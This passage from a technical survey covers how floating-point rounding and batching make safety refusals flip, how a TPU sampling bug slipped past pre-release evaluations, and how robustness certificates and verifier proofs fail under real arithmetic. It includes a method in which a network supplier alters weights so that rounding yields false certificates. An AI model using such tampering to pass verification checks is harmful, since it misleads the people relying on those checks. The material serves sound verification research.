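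In an initial test on three small models, automatically scored labels changed for 0.51% of the safety prompts and 0.14% of the controls. One reviewer read 63 of the changed answers and found a real change in behaviour in only 17. Most of the others were refusals in different words. Correcting for this lowers the rate of real changes to about 0.16%. A larger test with 15 models found no general tendency for labels to change more often on safety prompts than on controls. The rate for safety prompts ranged from zero to 2.39% depending on the model, with 159 answers changing from compliance to refusal and 81 changing the other way.

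In a separate test, Kadadekar kept the batch size at eight and varied the requests that accompanied the target prompt. The overall refusal rate didn't change detectably, but the test could reliably detect only differences of 4.7 percentage points or more, so a drop from 95% to 92% would probably have gone undetected.

Of the 31 flips with a clear direction in that test, 28 went from safe to unsafe. Kadadekar gives a 95% confidence interval of 75 to 97% for the unsafe share. That interval is calculated as if the 31 flips were independent, but they are pooled from three batch conditions, so it is too narrow if some prompts flipped in more than one. Server records confirmed only 22.1% of the intended groupings, so in many cases the requests may never have shared a batch. The paper is inconsistent about whether a language model or a set of text patterns scored these answers, which matters because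 automatic scoring had produced most of the apparent flips in the initial test. The lean towards unsafe answers is worth following up, but it is weak evidence of a hazard, especially as the flips in the 15-model test leaned towards safe answers.

The evidence about the cause is better. Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose labels had changed in the initial test, using one type of GPU. With standard vLLM, 22 labels and 25 texts changed, but none changed with batch-invariant kernels, so batch-dependent arithmetic caused those flips. The experiment did not include the 31 flips from the test of neighbouring requests, and nobody has shown that batch-invariant kernels would prevent them too.

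These rates come from small models, mostly run in fp16. Flips might be more common in a service that runs in bf16, because bf16 has larger rounding errors.

### Separating random sampling from rounding

Many services sample tokens at random instead of decoding greedily, so a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time, even without any difference in rounding. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured both kinds of variation on 876 harmful requests and four models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered every request five times at each of four temperatures, with a different random seed each time. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or compliance, and a request counted as flipped if its five labels were not all the same.

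On average, 7.8% of requests flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. At temperature 0 the program decodes greedily and the seed has no effect, but some of the flips came from the judge rather than from rounding. For Qwen 2.5, 154 requests each produced five byte-identical answers, and the judge still gave mixed labels to nine of them. Larsen concludes that at least nine of that model's 81 flips were the judge's errors. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other requests, it would have produced about 51 of the 81. The judge was much more consistent for Llama 3.1, giving mixed labels to only one of 643 sets of identical answers, so most of that model's flips probably came from changes in the text.

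The texts themselves varied at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 gave five identical answers to 73.4% of the requests, while Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. Larsen attributes this to floating-point differences between batches, which is plausible, but the study did not include a batch-invariant run to confirm it.

The 7.8% isn't comparable with Kadadekar's 0.16%. Larsen counted a flip if any of five answers differed, used three labels instead of two, and tested only harmful requests, including many for copyrighted text, on which the models' answers were especially inconsistent. Flip rates of this kind also rise with the number of repeats, because each extra run is another chance to differ. A steadier measure is how often one run agrees with the majority of five. For Llama 3.1, one run matched the majority on 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. One greedy run per prompt therefore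 gives a fairly good estimate of the overall refusal rate. At temperature 1, even three runs per prompt matched the majority of five only 94.8% of the time.

When a service samples at random, rounding adds little to the uncertainty of an average. Yuan and colleagues also ran their models with random sampling, 16 or 64 times on each of the 30 AIME24 problems. The standard deviations of average accuracy across six set-ups were at most 1.9 points with 16 runs and 0.9 with 64. Ordinary sampling error alone can reach 2.3 points with 16 runs and 1.1 with 64, so it could account for this variance, which they attribute to limited precision. Fixing the seed should in principle remove sampling error from a comparison, but once rounding changes one token, the same seed no longer produces the same text. The set-ups then behave like separate random samples, and averaging more runs reduces the difference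 between them.

Batch invariance and a fixed seed together make a sampled answer exactly repeatable, which helps a tester investigate a failure. That answer isn't necessarily representative, because real users get new random draws, so a tester still needs many seeds to estimate how often the model complies.

### Why choosing a token removes small errors

In ordinary text generation, rounding errors don't build up steadily from one token to the next. Only the chosen token passes from the last layer back to the first. If two runs choose the same token, both look up the same stored vector, and the difference between their scores disappears. Some error remains in the cache of earlier results, but each layer reads only what the same layer stored for earlier tokens, so an error can travel up through the layers only once before it reaches a choice of token. The error goes no further unless it changes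 that choice, in which case the runs diverge.

Some recent methods give up this protection. Instead of choosing a token, they feed the network an average of all the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities:

x_next = Σ p_t e_t,

where p_t is the probability of token t and e_t its vector. One such method, Soft Thinking, lets a model reason in these averages before it writes an answer. Any error in the probabilities now enters the next input, passes through every layer again and returns once more.

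Whether the error grows depends on the loop. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a simplified version in which the prompt stays fixed and the network reads one fed-back vector at a time. Over n steps, a small difference d between two runs becomes roughly

d × e^(λn),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average growth rate per step. If λ is negative the difference shrinks, and the loop typically settles into a repeating cycle of text. If λ is positive the difference grows, and Jones calls the loop chaotic when it also shows no repeating cycle. With λ = 0.3, a difference of 10⁻¹⁵ takes about 100 steps to reach 1%.

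Jones varied the temperature and the strength of a fixed vector added inside a small Qwen model, which moved the loop between chaotic and periodic behaviour. He then ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic cases twice in fp64, changing only how the software grouped the cases into batches. The two runs drifted more than 1% apart in 190 of the chaotic cases, but stayed within 1% for all 1,500 steps in 182 of the periodic ones. Their most probable tokens eventually differed in 173 of the chaotic cases and seven of the periodic ones. When he kept the matrix shapes fixed, every pair of runs was identical to the last bit, which confirms that the grouping caused the differences.

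A more precise number format only delays the separation of runs in a chaotic loop, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the precision. In bf16, the starting error is so large that almost all the runs separated within one or two steps, including the periodic ones. The fp64 results for periodic loops therefore don't show that runs will stay together on a service that uses bf16.

Continuous feedback removes a safeguard, but the following tests don't establish how often a working system would give a different answer as a result. Jones ran Soft Thinking with its published settings on 256 school mathematics problems, in batches of 16 and then of 8. Changing the batch size changed 21% of the answers, compared with 2.3% for greedy step-by-step reasoning. But when the same procedure fed back only the most probable token, 17.6% of the answers changed, which is not clearly different from 21%.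 The procedure also solved no more than 30% of the problems, while greedy reasoning solved 89%. In three models built for reasoning, nearly all the changed answers came from problems on which the model reached its token limit. When the model finished within the limit at both batch sizes, only 3 of 480 answers changed with soft feedback and none of 477 with ordinary sampled tokens.

### A sampling fault in a deployed service

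Numerical differences can also cause errors without a near-tie if they trigger a software bug. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such a case in the service for its Claude models. The models computed token probabilities in bf16, but the compiler for Google's TPU chips converted some operations to fp32 to save time. Two parts of the program then ranked different tokens as the most probable, and the program sometimes excluded the top token from consideration. Engineers noticed this at temperature 0 in December 2024 and added a workaround.

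In August 2025 Anthropic rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which had been hiding a second fault. A fast approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. The company switched to an exact routine and moved some further operations to fp32.

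The faulty routine could discard the leading token however large its lead was. Batch-invariant arithmetic in the network wouldn't have prevented this if the fault lay in the later step that picks the token. Anthropic's checks before release, including safety evaluations, didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated wrong token. The company has since committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Only a test on the real service, at the batch sizes used there, could be expected to find this kind of fault.

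### A protocol for repeated tests

Before testing, the tester needs to decide whether to fix or vary the batch. Fixing it makes sense if the service is batch-invariant, or if the aim is to compare two versions of a model without interference from server load. Otherwise the tester should vary it by running each prompt alone, in small and large batches, and alongside the kinds of requests the service normally receives. The server's logs should record which requests shared a batch. The tests should use the same number format, software version, and type and number of GPUs as the service, and the report should list them.

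The number of repeats depends on the claim. For an average refusal rate under greedy decoding, one run per prompt is usually enough, with a second under heavy load as a check. A claim that the model never complies with a particular request needs far more runs. If n independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), so 300 clean runs rule out only rates above about 1%. Greedy runs with the same batch produce the same output, so they count as one run.

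Recording the top token's lead at each position helps identify which prompts to repeat most. These are the prompts whose refusal rests on a lead smaller than the measured rounding error, particularly if the narrow lead comes in the first few tokens, where the answer often turns towards refusal or compliance. For sampled decoding, the probability of the refusing tokens is more informative than the lead. Counting the answers whose text changes with the batch is a quick way to compare whole models and needs no judge. Across Kadadekar's 15 models, the share of these answers correlated closely with the share of refusals that flipped (r = 0.91), although some correlation is inevitable because a label can't properly change unless the text does.

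Where a judge is needed, it should label each distinct text once, so that identical answers can't receive different labels. A person should then read every apparent flip, since about three-quarters of the candidate flips in Kadadekar's initial test were scoring errors.

The report should give the number of flips in each direction as well as the change in the average. In the 15-model test, changing the batch moved 159 responses towards refusal and turned 81 refusals into compliance. The average would show only a net gain of 78 refusals.

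## Matching a robustness proof to the deployed arithmetic

Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. A robustness certificate is a proof about a whole region of inputs, namely that no input within a chosen distance of a given one changes the network's classification. For a network N, an input x and a radius ε, it states that

if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then N puts x′ in the same class as x.

The usual examples are image classifiers, because a tiny change to an image shouldn't alter what it shows. The distance between two images may be the Euclidean distance or the largest change to any single pixel.

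A simple kind of proof uses a Lipschitz constant, which is an upper limit on how fast a quantity can change as the input moves. Suppose that the top class leads a rival by m(x), and that this lead changes by at most L per unit of distance. The rival can't catch up within the radius if

m(x) > Lε.

If the lead is 0.6, L = 1.5 and ε = 0.3, the lead can fall by at most 0.45, so it stays positive. A certifier repeats this check for every rival class, which takes milliseconds. Some robust inputs fail the check because L usually exceeds the true rate of change near x. Researchers call such a method incomplete. A complete verifier decides every case, but its search can take far longer.

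In either method, N is normally the real-valued model. Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that the deployed network has no useful Lipschitz constant, because rounding can move its output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are.

### Two kinds of soundness

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true of the system being verified. Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, where those properties hold for the real-valued model, from practical soundness, where they hold for the deployed network under every order of operations its environment might use.

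A verifier runs on a computer too, so it has to allow for its own rounding. Interval arithmetic, a standard way to do this, replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, and after every operation it rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. The final interval always contains the exact real result, which gives theoretical soundness. Szász and colleagues prove that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness.

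Suppose that class A's score is the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ and class B's score is always 0.5. The exact sum is 1, so A should win. A verifier that cancels the two large terms first does no rounding and gets the interval [1, 1], which proves that A wins. But a deployed program that adds from left to right in fp32 rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴, gets 0 and chooses B. The interval is correct for real numbers but doesn't contain the score that the program computes.

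If the verifier adds in the program's order, 2²⁴ + 1 gives the interval [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2], and subtracting 2²⁴ leaves [0, 2]. This interval contains both 0 and 1, so the verifier rightly withholds the certificate. The verifier must also match the program's precision, because adding from left to right in fp64 gives [1, 1] again.

Interval bounds hold for the deployed program if the verifier performs the same operations in the same order and keeps each result in the same format or a coarser one. The program must also round every operation correctly and avoid overflow. This is because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. If the exact result of an operation lies between two bounds, the program's rounded result lies between those bounds after the verifier rounds them outwards.

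An analyst often doesn't know the order in which the deployed system adds numbers. *TAO* mentions tools such as FPRev, which work out the order used by a given combination of software and hardware. If the order can vary, finding one order isn't enough, and there are 34,459,425 ways to add just ten numbers two at a time. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute than theoretical soundness. A verifier can avoid checking each order by using a worst-case bound that holds for all of them, but that bound is wider.

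Szász and colleagues tested several well-known verifiers on networks built to behave differently depending on the precision or order of the arithmetic, and all the verifiers were vulnerable. Few verifiers attempt practical soundness. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou and nnenum among those that assume real arithmetic in the network and in their own calculations. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, still describe a significant gap between theoretical soundness and practical implementation.

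### False certificates for ordinary and altered networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already shown that rounding can produce false certificates for networks that nobody has tampered with. They trained classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. For each test image, they looked for a dimmed copy that MIPVerify only just certified, then for an image within the permitted distance of that copy that the actual program classified differently.

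They tried 32 images from each dataset on five implementations of the network's convolution layers and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The success rate depended heavily on the implementation. On CIFAR-10, they succeeded in 25 of 32 cases against a fast GPU algorithm with large rounding errors, but in only 6 of 32 against another GPU routine.

Jia and Rinard reject verifying a slightly larger radius as a way to account for numerical error, for example verifying 0.1 to support a claim about 0.09999. They argue that no one has proved that the extra distance covers the error, which may be much larger in some networks.

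Incomplete verifiers looked safer. One of them, CROWN, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, so its conservative bounds happened to exclude the risky cases. Jia and Rinard could get a false certificate from CROWN only by choosing the network's weights themselves.

Murray has since found false certificates from an incomplete method on unaltered networks. The certifier uses Lipschitz constants, computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, but the proof applies only to the real-valued model. Murray searched near the decision boundaries of three image classifiers and stopped after finding 30 false certificates for each. In fp32, their radii lay between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below any change of practical interest. In fp16, which has larger rounding errors, the radii reached 0.009.

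Murray then searched around ordinary test images at the radii normally used for these models. The table compares the original networks with versions whose weights Murray had altered to make the rounding errors about a million times larger. The alteration barely changed the real-valued model.

| Model | Radius | False certificates found, original weights | False certificates found, altered weights |
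|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0 | 24 (0.25% of certified images) |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 0 | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 0 | 370 (7.9%) |

The search can miss cases, so the zero counts don't prove that all the original certificates are correct, and the other counts are minimums. An accuracy test would not have exposed the altered networks. The altered MNIST network classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before the change.

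For an ordinary fp32 network from a trusted source, these results suggest that a certificate at a normal radius very probably holds for the deployed program, because most images pass the check by a much larger margin than rounding could remove. The certificate is much weaker evidence if the network's supplier might want to cheat, because the supplier can increase the rounding error without changing anything the certifier examines. Running the network in fp64 as well and comparing the scores would expose an alteration like Murray's, but it could miss a network that misbehaves only on special trigger inputs. Cases near the limit of what a verifier can prove also need care, even when the supplier is honest, because an attacker who controls only the input can search for them.

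### Murray's enlarged margin

Murray's remedy keeps the real-valued model's Lipschitz constant and subtracts a separate allowance for rounding. Let m̂(x) be the lead that the deployed network computes at x. The certifier accepts x if, for every rival class,

m̂(x) − Lε − (E_centre + E_ball) > 0.

E_centre bounds how much rounding can change the lead at x, and E_ball bounds how much it can change the lead at any input within the radius.

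At an input x′ near x, the deployed network's lead is at least the exact lead minus E_ball. By the Lipschitz property, the exact lead at x′ is at least the exact lead at x minus Lε. The exact lead at x is at least m̂(x) − E_centre. Together, these bounds show that the deployed network's lead at x′ is at least m̂(x) − E_centre − Lε − E_ball, which is the left-hand side of the condition. If this is positive, so is the deployed network's lead at x′.

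For a network with a single layer and no added constants, the rounding bound at an input of length r is, apart from a negligible term for extremely small products,

E(r) = κ × ‖ |w_a| + |w_b| ‖ × r, with κ = (1 + u)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1.

Here w_a and w_b are the weight vectors of the two classes, with each entry replaced by its absolute value before the vectors are added, n is the number of inputs, and u is the format's relative rounding error. E_centre uses r = ‖x‖, and E_ball uses r = ‖x‖ + ε.

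For example, with a 784-pixel image of length 9, a radius of 0.3, L = 1.5, and a combined weight vector of length 2, the lead must exceed 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 in real arithmetic. In fp32, κ is about 0.000047, so the two rounding bounds are about 0.00084 and 0.00087, and the required lead rises only to 0.4517. In fp16, κ is about 0.47, and the required lead rises to about 17.5.

In a deeper network, each layer magnifies the error it receives and adds its own. Murray bounds the total with the recurrence

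D_ℓ = α_ℓ D_(ℓ−1) + β_ℓ, starting from D₀ = 0,

where D_ℓ bounds the error after layer ℓ, α_ℓ is roughly the largest factor by which that layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector, and β_ℓ is the layer's own rounding error. At each layer the certifier also checks that no number can overflow, as the error bounds require.

The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified for fp32 networks. For the last column, an additional run in fp64 measures the error at x and the size of the activations, and these measurements give smaller estimates that replace some of the worst-case ones.

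| Model | Real arithmetic | Rounding included | Rounding included, with fp64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST (characters), 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

CIFAR-10 loses the most. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers but loses only about one percentage point, so network size doesn't explain the difference. CIFAR-10 images have more pixels and form longer vectors (29.2 on average, compared with 10.6), and the certified radius is smaller, so the allowance for rounding is large relative to the allowance for the input change.

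The certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-off calculation that took from a few seconds to about three minutes per model. It rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and at the normal radii it certified nothing for the altered networks. ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for floating-point execution, did much worse in its fp32 mode. On four of five image models, at most 0.02% of test images were both certified by ERAN and classified correctly by the network, although ERAN had a smaller region to cover.

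The guarantee holds only if the program rounds each operation to the nearest representable number and the network consists of fully connected layers with a simple activation function that causes no rounding. Murray ran the networks outside TensorFlow because TensorFlow's fp32 code replaces extremely small numbers with zero, which the main theory doesn't allow for (an extension does). The theory does not yet cover residual connections, smooth activation functions or fused GPU operations, all of which are common in language models. A proof assistant has checked the theory but not the Python program that produced the results.

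Murray's certifier proved nothing in fp16, for the reason the worked example suggests. Many chips multiply fp16 numbers but add the products in fp32, which would make the true error far smaller than the bound. Murray leaves modeling such chips to future work.

### Solvers that include the rounding

Complete verifiers such as MIPVerify turn the question into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A 0-or-1 unknown can record whether a neuron is active. The solver looks for the smallest lead in the region, and if that lead is positive, the network is robust there.

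Jia and Rinard point out that if the solver ran in exact fractions, its result would hold only for a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep-learning library that supports this. They consider it more practical for the solver to round its bounds outwards and include the network's rounding errors in the problem.

FMIPVerify, a verifier from 2024, combines mixed-integer programming with intervals that cover the floating-point results. Murray reports that FMIPVerify was tested on images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's own. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) instead translate the network into C code and give it to general program verifiers that model floating-point operations. This brings the proof closer to the program that runs. Their benchmark includes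 networks with up to 170,000 weights, but according to Murray the program verifiers solve few of the benchmark's problems.

Fixed-point arithmetic removes much of the difficulty. A fixed-point number is an integer multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/256, and is stored as that integer. Integer addition is exact and gives the same total in any order, provided the total fits in the available bits. The program still has to round products, but it does so at known points and by a known rule, so a verifier can reproduce the rounding exactly.

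Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, built a mixed-integer program that follows this arithmetic bit by bit, for processors that handle only whole numbers. On most benchmarks, their method solved considerably more problems than earlier solvers that reason about individual bits. It took about a tenth of the time on problems both could solve.

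Jia and Rinard suggest a related approach for floating-point hardware. If all activations are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. Rounding the computed sum to the nearest such multiple recovers the exact sum whenever

s₀s₁ > 2E,

where E is a bound on the implementation's error. With steps of 1/16 and 1/32, the sums are multiples of about 0.00195, so the method tolerates errors of up to 0.00097. In either approach the proof applies to the network with coarser numbers. The developer has to deploy that network and accept any loss of accuracy.

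### Checking every possible input

A network with few inputs may not need a symbolic proof. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system under development that advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers computed the best advice for millions of situations, but the resulting table took up two gigabytes. Other researchers compressed it into 45 small networks totalling 2.4 megabytes.

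Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, propose rounding the sensor readings to a fixed grid before they reach the network. If f is the network and q the rounding step, the aircraft runs

f_q(x) = f(q(x)).

Then f receives only the grid points, however many readings are possible, and a computer can try them all. Their version of the problem has 32 distances, 41 values for each of two angles, and four speeds for each aircraft, or 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 combinations. One processor core evaluated them all in 0.38 seconds for a small network and 0.87 seconds for a larger one.

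One safety rule involved only 60 grid points, and checking them took 0.002 seconds. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the network's internal calculations, needed 0.6 seconds for the small network and 171 seconds for the larger one. Rounding the inputs made the network run about 2% slower. The larger network gave the same advice as the original table at 98.54% of the grid points.

If the check runs on the same implementation as the aircraft, its results already include every rounding error, whatever the order of additions. The batch size must match too, because it could change the rounding. Jia and Rinard evaluated the grid points in large batches for speed, whereas an aircraft would probably process one situation at a time. A final safety check should run the grid points through the network exactly as the aircraft would.

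The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Even an 8 × 16 pixel greyscale image with 256 brightness levels has about 10³⁰⁸ possible values, so the method suits small controllers but not image classifiers.

### From a single decision to a flight path

Even a perfect proof that covers every input applies to only one decision at a time. A standard ACAS Xu rule requires the network to order a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A network could obey that rule and still cause a collision, because the turn might come too late or a later decision might reverse it. Collision avoidance is a closed loop, in which each decision changes the aircraft's position and the new position determines the next decision.

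Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole control loop. The aircraft move continuously, but the controller gives a new command only once a second. The turn rate is constant between commands, so the equations of motion have an exact solution, which maps a set of positions and velocities one second forwards or backwards.

They worked backwards from collisions, which they defined as a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet at the same altitude. They divided these situations into small regions and calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier. They then rounded the positions, angles and speeds to a grid and ran the networks on the rounded values to check whether the controller would have given the necessary command there. They repeated this second by second until a path either became impossible or reached the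 edge of the system's operating range.

If every path becomes impossible, the system with rounded inputs is safe. If a path reaches the edge, the method replays it with the original networks and unrounded inputs. If no collision follows, the method makes the grid finer and repeats the process.

The first attempt covered the full range of speeds and divided the collisions into 1,267,200 regions. Within a minute, it found collisions that also occurred in the original system. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the controller turned it back. A later search, which assumed a slow intruder, also found collisions in the original system. In one of these, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, as the angle to the other aircraft passed from −π to π. These angles represent the same direction but are very different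 inputs to the network. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

These failures occurred under favourable assumptions, including perfect sensors, immediate execution of every command and an intruder that flies straight. Random simulation would have missed many of them. For aircraft on different altitude paths, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced an average of 0.07 collisions. In 150 million such encounters, no collision occurred with the own aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

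Bak and Tran proved in about 32 minutes that the system with rounded inputs is safe when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. That proof doesn't cover the original system, which can give different advice for readings between grid points. The proof would apply to the aircraft only if it used the rounded inputs.

The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 1,200 feet per second, get 2,400 feet closer in that time, so they could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between two checks. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to continuous time by enlarging the regions, but they did not do so in these experiments.

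One could instead model the controller as acting continuously. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) does this for a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Earlier work had assumed one command per second. More frequent commands usually improve control, but the analysis adds approximation error at every step, so the area that researchers could prove safe shrank as the controller became faster. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues avoid this by dividing the possible states into cells and replacing the controller in each cell with a linear formula plus a margin for error.

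A proof for continuous control doesn't automatically apply to a controller that acts at intervals. Suppose that a vehicle is a distance p from the centre line and the controller steers it back at a speed of 3p per second. With continuous control, the distance always shrinks towards zero. If the controller measures p only once every δ seconds and holds its command in between, each step gives

p_new = (1 − 3δ) p_old.

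At ten commands a second, the vehicle's offset p from the line shrinks by 30% per step. At one command a second, p_new = −2p_old, so the vehicle overshoots the line and ends up twice as far away on the other side. Before using a continuous-time proof for such a controller, an analyst has to bound how far the vehicle can move between commands and show that the proof still holds with that delay.

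## Theorems that assume exact real numbers

Murray's certifier can allow for rounding because its theorem guarantees a lead of a definite size, which one can compare with the rounding error. Other theorems about transformers give no such quantity, because a step in the proof uses unlimited precision. Their conclusions may therefore fail on any machine with a fixed number format, however precise that format is.

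One sign of such a step is a quantity that needs more digits as the input or the computation gets longer. Another is a condition like "these two vectors differ", which can hold even when the difference is too small to store. A reader can then replace the exact real numbers in that step with a fixed number format and check which conclusions still follow.

### Storing a whole memory in one number

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite set of rules and an unlimited memory tape. A class of networks is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. This matters for safety because no algorithm can answer every question about what Turing machines will do, and people sometimes conclude from this that nobody could verify a Turing-complete AI system.

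Siegelmann and Sontag proved in the 1990s that recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, are Turing-complete even with a fixed number of neurons. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, summarise how. The network keeps an unlimited stack of bits in a single number, writing each 1 as the digit 3 and each 0 as the digit 1 in base 4. The stack 100110 becomes

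x = 3/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + 3/256 + 3/1024 + 1/4096 ≈ 0.84302.

To read the top bit, the network computes 4x − 2 and clips the result to the range 0 to 1, which gives exactly the value of the bit. To remove the top bit, it computes 4x − 3 if the bit is 1 and 4x − 1 if it is 0. To add a bit, it computes (x + 3)/4 for a 1 and (x + 1)/4 for a 0. Two such stacks can simulate a Turing machine's tape.

Each bit on the stack uses two bits of the number, so the scheme holds four stack bits in bf16, 12 in fp32 and about 26 in fp64. In bf16 the number above rounds to 0.84375, whose base-4 digits are 3, 1, 2, 0. The third digit is no longer a valid code, and the rest of the stack is lost.

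Pérez and colleagues' proof for transformers spreads the memory over the sequence. At each step the transformer outputs the Turing machine's current state and the symbol it is reading. To find out what a tape cell contains, the transformer attends to the last step at which the machine visited that cell. It distinguishes the earlier steps by their position encodings, the numbers added to each token's vector to mark its place. Pérez and colleagues say these encodings are the part that needs arbitrary precision. A fixed format allows only finitely many different encodings, so they have the same effect as a larger alphabet. Pérez and colleagues had already shown that without position encodings, their transformer's output depends only on the proportions of the symbols in its input, so it can't determine whether a string contains an even number of a's. With fixed precision, the transformer in their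 proof is therefore no longer Turing-complete.

### What fixed and logarithmic precision allow

Theorists have since worked out what remains of these results at each level of precision. "Logarithmic precision" means the number of bits grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length n, so there are about enough bits to count the tokens. Counting a thousand tokens takes 10 bits, and counting a million takes 20.

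The results use complexity classes, which are sets of problems. AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with n. TC⁰ also allows gates that output 1 when most of their inputs are 1, a function that AC⁰ circuits provably can't compute. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The table follows Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). The table's second column gives the number of intermediate tokens ("chain of thought") the model may write before it answers.

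| Precision | Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None, or about log n | Only problems in AC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | Polynomial in n | Exactly P, if attention averages over the top-scoring positions |
| Logarithmic | Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can |

The result in the last row doesn't make any actual machine Turing-complete, because an actual machine's number format doesn't get more precise as the text gets longer. Counting by ones is exact up to 16,777,216 in fp32 and only up to 256 in bf16. A theorem about logarithmic precision applies to such a machine only up to some text length.

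The results for fixed precision have a similar problem, since they describe what happens as n grows without limit. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) studies fixed-precision transformers that use ordinary softmax attention, have no position encodings, and let each position read only earlier ones. It shows that they can recognise exactly the languages definable in a logic whose only reference to time is "at some earlier point". Equivalently, these are the languages that a simple state machine can recognise without ever returning to a state it has left. Such a machine can check whether an a occurred before a b, but not whether the number of a's is even, because it would have to keep switching between two states.

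Li and Cotterell's proof depends on rounding. If attention spreads evenly over n tokens, each receives a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero for large enough n. In fp16 this happens at about 33 million tokens, or just above 16,384 on hardware that replaces extremely small numbers with zero. In bf16, which has a much wider range, it takes more than 10³⁸ tokens. Li and Cotterell also trained transformers on a range of languages and tested them on longer strings. The models were always right on languages inside the predicted class and always made errors on languages outside it. These results are good evidence that the class predicts what transformers learn, but weaker evidence that rounding is the reason, since evenly spread attention would round to zero only at lengths far beyond ordinary training strings.

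Some constructions do survive rounding at realistic lengths. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, build a transformer that imitates a Turing machine for up to a chosen number of steps. Its depth and width grow with the logarithm of that number, while its precision hardly grows at all. Position numbers are spread over many activations, one binary digit each, so every activation is meant to be −1, 0 or 1. The proof also keeps the best attention score well clear of the next best. If the gap is β, the attention weights differ from a perfect choice of the best positions by at most

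2n e^(−β)

in total. For a million tokens and a gap of 20, that is about 0.004. An extra layer then moves any activation within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 back to that value, so errors never accumulate. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bf16 suffices for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, whereas rounding can break earlier logarithmic-precision constructions at short lengths even with 32 bits.

In a test of this idea on Sudoku, a six-layer model trained to write out a search procedure did badly on puzzles that needed around 16,000 tokens. Adding two layers fixed this, but switching from bf16 to fp32 made almost no difference. At least for this task, a theory in which longer reasoning requires more precision would have led to the wrong remedy.

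The number of steps still has to be chosen before the network is built. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, ask instead what one fixed transformer can do on inputs of every length. They prove that with finite precision it can't do exact arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length. They also prove a limit that holds even with infinite precision. If two inputs of length n differ in one token, not the last, the outputs of a transformer with L layers differ by at most

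C (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

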